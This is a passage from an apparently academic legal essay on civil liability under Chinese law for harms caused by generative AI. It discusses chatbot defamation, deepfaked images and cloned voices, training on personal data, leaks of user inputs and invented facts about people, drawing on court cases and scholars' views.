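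The provider's task is then to stop the chatbot from generating the falsehood again. Xu would also have the provider warn users about the problem and restrict those who deliberately provoke the output. Xiong would require changes to the model's parameters only where a particular prompt reliably produces the infringing content. For an error that appears once in a hundred attempts, filtering the output seems more realistic. The filter would have to be narrow, because blocking every answer that mentions Walters would also remove accurate information about his radio show. But a filter that catches only the word "embezzlement" would miss "stole from the foundation".

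Xu does not expect the provider to guarantee that the falsehood will never return. He thinks the extent of its duty depends on its business model and the state of the technology, and that the duty should end after a limited time, though he does not propose a fixed period. It might sensibly last until the provider has shown, by repeated testing, that a new version of the model no longer produces the falsehood. If the provider cannot reproduce the output, Xu would require it to tell the person who complained.

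Other scholars doubt that the rule can serve this purpose. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* describes a systemic failure of notice and deletion, and proposes continuing control over how the model generates content. Another objection is that no user posted the text, so nobody can send the counter-notice that protects a lawful post from removal. Xu does not think this is enough to exclude the rule, but it does mean that the provider must itself check the complaint, since a politician could otherwise use the procedure to suppress a true story.

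A notice would also matter under Cheng's approach. He treats a provider as acting intentionally if it does nothing when it knows, or should know, that its data or model will produce defamatory statements. "Should know" sounds more like negligence than intent, but a provider that ignores a clear notice can hardly deny that it knew.

### Low damages and targeted corrections

Xu expects damages to be low even when the claimant wins. He applies the factors in Article 998 to the amount as well as to liability, citing a 2020 article by Wang. He points out that a single conversation has a small audience, that the provider does not intend to defame anyone, and that its fault is at most negligence before it receives a notice. He also counts the state's encouragement of the AI industry in the provider's favour. This is hard to justify, since the industry's strategic value does not affect how badly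 a false accusation hurts someone.

Financial loss is hard to prove because people do not normally license their reputations, so there is no market price. Damages for emotional distress require serious harm, and Xu thinks there will usually be none unless the provider ignored a valid notice. He suggests the legislature set fixed sums for infringements of personality rights by generative AI, so that victims who cannot prove their loss still receive something. For harm that has not yet happened, he would allow damages if the chatbot is likely to repeat the falsehood and the provider cannot do much to reduce the risk.

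Xu also would not hold the provider liable for what other people do with the output. If the journalist had printed the accusation, the journalist would have been responsible for the harm from the article. Cheng similarly regards repeating a chatbot's answer as a new publication, and considers the person who repeats it liable if they failed to make reasonable checks. A Beijing court took a similar approach to a defendant who had spread an AI-generated video that defamed a livestreaming company. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that the court ordered a public apology.

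Xu's argument from small audiences fails when a chatbot gives the same false answer to everyone who asks about a well-known person. Even in ordinary cases, low damages awards give a provider little reason to improve its system. Xu concedes this, describing the problem as many very small infringements, few of which lead to lawsuits. He would leave deterrence to administrative penalties.

He thinks a correction helps the victim more than a large award. The provider should search its records for users who received the falsehood and send each of them a clarification. This reaches the people whose opinion of the victim may have changed, without repeating the accusation to everyone else. Xu would not normally add an apology, because courts mostly order those for intentional wrongs and a correction is enough to repair the harm.

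The method depends on the provider's records. Xu says OpenAI keeps them for 30 days, and he accepts that privacy law may prevent a provider from searching users' conversations. As a fallback, he proposes a public page of corrections on the provider's website, like the one where the shopping platform Taobao lists sellers who break its rules. Someone who learns of a false answer two months later might have to settle for that page, and the users who saw the original answer have little reason to visit it.

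## Faked images, cloned voices and personal data

In a WeChat group for photographers, a member surnamed Sun fed another member's profile photo into AI software without permission. The software produced an anime-style picture in revealing clothes, which Sun posted to the group. The other member objected several times, but Sun made more pictures from the same photo, including one of a figure with wooden legs and three arms, and sent them privately to the member. The Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院, 2025) describes the case in *涉人工智能典型案例*, a collection of eight AI disputes.

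The court found that the posted picture infringed the claimant's likeness, because group members could tell who was in it from the face shape, the pose and the conversation around it. It also infringed the claimant's reputation, because the exposed chest set off crude remarks in the group. Sun sent the later pictures only to the claimant, which would normally rule out a reputation claim, so the court relied on human dignity instead. Chinese law protects human dignity through a general personality right. The court ordered Sun to apologize publicly and pay damages for emotional distress.

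In the passage Cheng quotes from the judgment, the court calls the software an "AI tool" and Sun its user. Sun decided to generate and post the pictures, knew that a large group would see them, and carried on after the claimant objected. The court therefore readily found intent. But the claimant sued only Sun, so the judgment does not establish that the software's provider was free of blame.

This need not conflict with Cheng's view that a chatbot's output is the provider's own act, because he accepts that users can contribute to the harm through their own fault and that the provider need not bear all of the liability. When a user uploads a photo and gives instructions for the picture made from it, there is a clear case for putting most of the liability on the user.

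### A cloned voice and five companies

In April 2024 the same court decided what Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, describes as China's first AI voice case, in which responsibility was harder to trace. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave the audio to a software company, which used a single recording to build a text-to-speech product and sold it through a cloud platform. A reseller bought the product for an app operator, which connected it to its own platform through a programming interface and used it unchanged. Yin discovered the copying after works using the voice had spread across several well-known apps.

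Yin had agreed to make the recordings but not to have the voice cloned. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to license the speaker's voice for AI use, so the software company's contract with the media company was no defence. A synthetic voice infringes if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and style of speaking. The court compared the product with Yin's voice and found them highly consistent.

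The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan. The court based the sum on the circumstances of the infringement, the value of similar products and the number of plays. The reseller, the cloud platform and the app operator paid nothing because they were not at fault, presumably since they had dealt in a finished product with no sign that the voice was unlicensed. The app operator and the software company also had to apologize in writing. Ordering an apology from an app operator that was not at fault is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that courts mostly order apologies for intentional wrongs.

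A defendant can less easily claim ignorance when the voice belongs to someone famous. In another case in the court's collection, an online shop hired a promoter to sell books on family education. The promoter made videos that combined footage of Li, a well-known speaker on education and parenting, with an AI imitation of Li's voice. The shop had commissioned the videos, profited from them and could review them on the platform. Since they used Li's face and voice so heavily, the shop should have checked whether Li had agreed. The court held it jointly liable with the promoter.

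### What the provider could have prevented

A provider can also lose the argument that it only supplied a tool. Xu cites a dispute with a 2020 docket number over a bookkeeping app that let users create an "AI companion" with a name, a picture and a relationship such as lover or sibling. Many users chose a celebrity surnamed He. The company sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. It also invited users to upload pictures and dialogue, which the software sent in chats as picture messages and flirtatious lines.

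The Beijing court held the company liable as a content provider for infringing He's name, likeness and general personality right. Users had supplied the material, but the company had organized and encouraged this through its rules and algorithms. Sun, by contrast, may have misused software that had many innocent uses.

Most image generators fall between these cases, and a court would have to look at what the provider could have done to prevent the misuse. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for media that AI generates or alters, help with this. Cheng explains that providers must review users' inputs and the outputs by technical or manual means, maintain a database of features for recognizing unlawful content, and keep logs. They must also warn, restrict, suspend or ban users who break the rules. Article 14 requires a service that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to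 inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their separate consent.

Wang's position on deepfakes can only be inferred, because neither Xu nor Cheng cites Wang on likeness, voice or dividing liability with a user. Under Wang's two-step test, a court would first check whether the provider had met its duties of review, and then whether the technology of the time could have blocked the picture. Nudity filters have long existed, so a provider without one would probably have been negligent over the picture Sun posted. If Sun had kept to wooden legs and extra arms, a filter could hardly have distinguished the insult from fantasy art, and the provider would have been at fault only if it ignored a complaint.

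Scholars also disagree about who should pay if both the user and the provider were at fault. Cheng favours joint liability, as with defamation. Under Yang Xianbin's scheme of supplementary liability, the claimant would normally claim from Sun first. The provider would cover an appropriate share of what Sun could not pay, and could then recover that money from Sun. Yang would bar this recovery where the user supplied unlawful input and spread the result, because the provider had failed in its review duties. This seems too generous to the user, since the provider's carelessness is a good reason to make it compensate the claimant but not to spare someone like Sun from repaying the provider.

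CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* reports that, under the court's September 2026 guidance, users who deliberately prompt a system to produce infringing content may be liable, as may providers that fail to act after a notice. Courts may also grant injunctions against serious and irreversible harm, for example when someone alters a person's face to spread false sexual claims. A quick injunction would probably help the victim more than damages two years later.

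Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that, under the guidance, training a model on someone's voice without permission, in order to produce a recognizable imitation, is itself an infringement. Yin could therefore have taken action against the software company before it sold any copies.

### What users owe

Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (刘承韪, 马瑞聪, 2025) discuss users' duty of care in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*. In their view, people may use generative AI freely by default, except where the use is prohibited or a contract requires someone to do the work personally. Ordinary users would have to label AI content and check the results. Liu and Ma derive both duties from a general duty not to endanger others in one's dealings with them.

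Businesses serving consumers, and users who process other people's personal information, would also have to disclose and explain their use of AI. Professional users whose work creates high risk would have further duties to manage that risk, control the quality of their input data, and update and maintain the system. Users would have duties because they choose the prompt, the settings and the context in which the output appears.

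These duties suit careless users better than malicious ones. The shop that sold books with Li's voice would have avoided liability by checking the videos. Sun had seen the pictures and wanted them to be degrading, so a duty to check them would have changed nothing, and an "AI-generated" label would not have made them less humiliating. Ordinary liability for intentional wrongs already covers users like Sun.

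Wang's test and these duties are complementary. Whether the provider's filters were adequate and whether the shop should be excused for not checking a video are separate questions, so a court can assess each party's fault separately and then decide how they share the damages.

### Collecting data for training

The Beijing court's face-swap case shows why a claimant might rely on personal information instead of likeness. Liao, a video blogger who performed in historical dress, sued a company that had replaced Liao's face in the videos with other faces and offered the results to paying users as templates in a face-swapping app. The makeup, costumes, movements and camera cuts stayed the same, but the court held that these were separable from Liao as a person. Because viewers would recognize someone else, it found no infringement of likeness.

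Liao won the claim over personal information. To replace Liao's face, the company had collected videos showing it and used an algorithm to merge its features with those in another photo. This was processing personal information without consent, even though a third party supplied the technology. Liao received a written apology and compensation for emotional harm.

A company that trains a language model on forum posts processes personal information if the posts identify people. It is normally a processor, so Article 69 presumes that it was at fault. But someone whose posts are among billions of documents must still prove that the company used them and that this caused damage.

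Wang's support for fault liability is compatible with this presumption, because the Civil Code treats presumed fault as a form of fault liability. The passages in which Cheng and Xu cite Wang on generative AI do not cover training data, leaks or personal information in outputs. For training, the two-step test would begin with whether the company had consent or another legal basis. A company with neither could not use the limits of technology as an excuse, since it could have left the posts out.

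Zhang would make it easier to find a legal basis for training on personal data. For public information, he would interpret the purpose for which it was made public broadly enough to include training. For other information, he would keep consent as the basis but relax the rule that ties processing to a specific purpose and adjust the requirements for notice and consent. In return, providers would have strict security duties, and people could still exercise their rights over their data as far as the technology allows.

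The Supreme People's Court takes a similar approach but sets more conditions. Zhao explains that processing without consent must stay within a reasonable scope, and that the person must not have expressly objected. Consent is still necessary if the processing significantly affects the person's rights. To judge what is reasonable, courts consider how the processing relates to the model's function, how sensitive the information is, and which uses the person could have anticipated. For example, someone who posts a restaurant review under their own name might expect strangers to read it, and perhaps a model to learn from it, but would hardly expect a model to build a profile of their health from ten years of reviews.

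Ye Xiongbiao (叶雄彪, 2025) doubts that such adjustments are enough. Ye argues in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* that the existing rules cannot work effectively for generative AI, and that the state should compel designers, developers and providers to control the risks. Zhang also wants regulators to take the lead, so the two differ mainly over how much freedom companies should have to collect data. Ye's doubts are persuasive on consent, because few people will ever learn that a model was trained on their posts, and fewer could show how it harmed them.

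### Leaks of what users type

A user may also reveal personal information to the chatbot directly. Zhong Lun (2024), a Chinese law firm, explains that this information can reach strangers even without a break-in, because the provider may use conversations to train the model further, and the model may then reproduce parts of them in its answers to other people. The firm cites press reports from March 2023 of several leaks at one company, where employees had typed confidential business information into ChatGPT.

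Article 11 of the Interim Measures addresses this risk by requiring providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share inputs that identify the user. Cheng's rule that breach of a legal duty counts as negligence would work well here, because a court can check what the provider stored and who had access to it. If the provider had complied with Article 11, a court applying Wang's second step would consider whether available safeguards, such as removing names before training, would have prevented the leak.

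Presumed fault applies only if the leaked material is personal information. A company whose source code appears in another user's answer would have to prove negligence under Article 1165 or rely on trade secret law, while a patient whose diagnosis appears in such an answer could rely on Article 69. If a clinic employee had typed in the diagnosis, the patient might also have a claim against the clinic, which is also a processor.

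Causation would probably be the main difficulty for the patient. The model might have obtained the diagnosis from the clinic's input or an old web page, or correctly inferred it from the patient's other details. The presumption does not help with this, and the provider holds most of the evidence. Zhu says causation is also especially hard to prove in claims over false personal information, and has written a separate article on generative AI cases where causation remains unclear.

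### Answers that reveal or invent facts

A chatbot may reveal something true, such as a person's home address, or invent something false. Truth is a defence to defamation but not to a claim over privacy or personal information. A false statement may also cause no loss of reputation, as in Cheng's example of a chatbot that describes a professor as an associate professor. The professor has no defamation claim but can ask the provider for a correction under Article 46 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

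For false statements, Zhu would presume fault only for processors. He would decide which interests the law protects using criteria that include how direct the infringement is, and would then combine the tests in Articles 1165 and 998.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about Chen, who has applied to be a bookkeeper. The chatbot invents a theft conviction, and the employer believes it and withdraws a job offer of 8,000 yuan a month. Chen is out of work for three months and loses 24,000 yuan. Chen has a copy of the conversation and an email in which the employer gives the conviction as the reason.

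If Chen sues for damage to reputation, Chen must prove under Article 1165 that the provider was negligent. Chen might show that it had ignored earlier complaints, or that competitors' chatbots refuse to state convictions without a source. If neither side produces evidence about the provider's precautions, Chen loses. If Article 69 applies, Chen must still prove the infringement, the loss and the causal link, but the provider must prove that it was not at fault, so Chen wins if there is no evidence about its precautions.

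The provider would therefore argue that it was not processing Chen's personal information, since there was no conviction to collect and the model had generated the statement only in reply to the employer. Chen could answer that the right to correct inaccurate information would make little sense if false information did not count as personal information. Zhu also classes invented facts about people as "incorrect personal information" (错误个人信息). Chen's argument would be stronger if the app had searched the web and confused Chen with a convicted thief of the same name, because it would then have retrieved and combined actual records.

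If courts accept Chen's argument in every case, almost any false statement about a named person will bring a presumption of fault, and the ordinary burden of proof in defamation will matter only for companies and other organizations. That may be fair to people in Chen's position, who cannot inspect the model. But it would be a large change to make through the definition of "processing", and Wu warns against this kind of extension.

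The provider could try to rebut the presumption by producing its test results and showing that it used the safeguards available at the time. Under Wang's test, the court would consider whether those safeguards could have stopped an unsupported statement about a conviction. If a court extended Zhang's compliance defence from training data to answers, Chen could lose even though a simple check for a source would have prevented the harm.

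The result would be different if a former colleague had asked the chatbot to write a fake court notice about Chen and sent it to the employer. The colleague would be the main wrongdoer, and the provider's liability would depend on whether it should have detected and refused the request. A private individual is probably not a processor, so Chen would have to prove the colleague's fault. The request for a forged notice would be enough to prove it.
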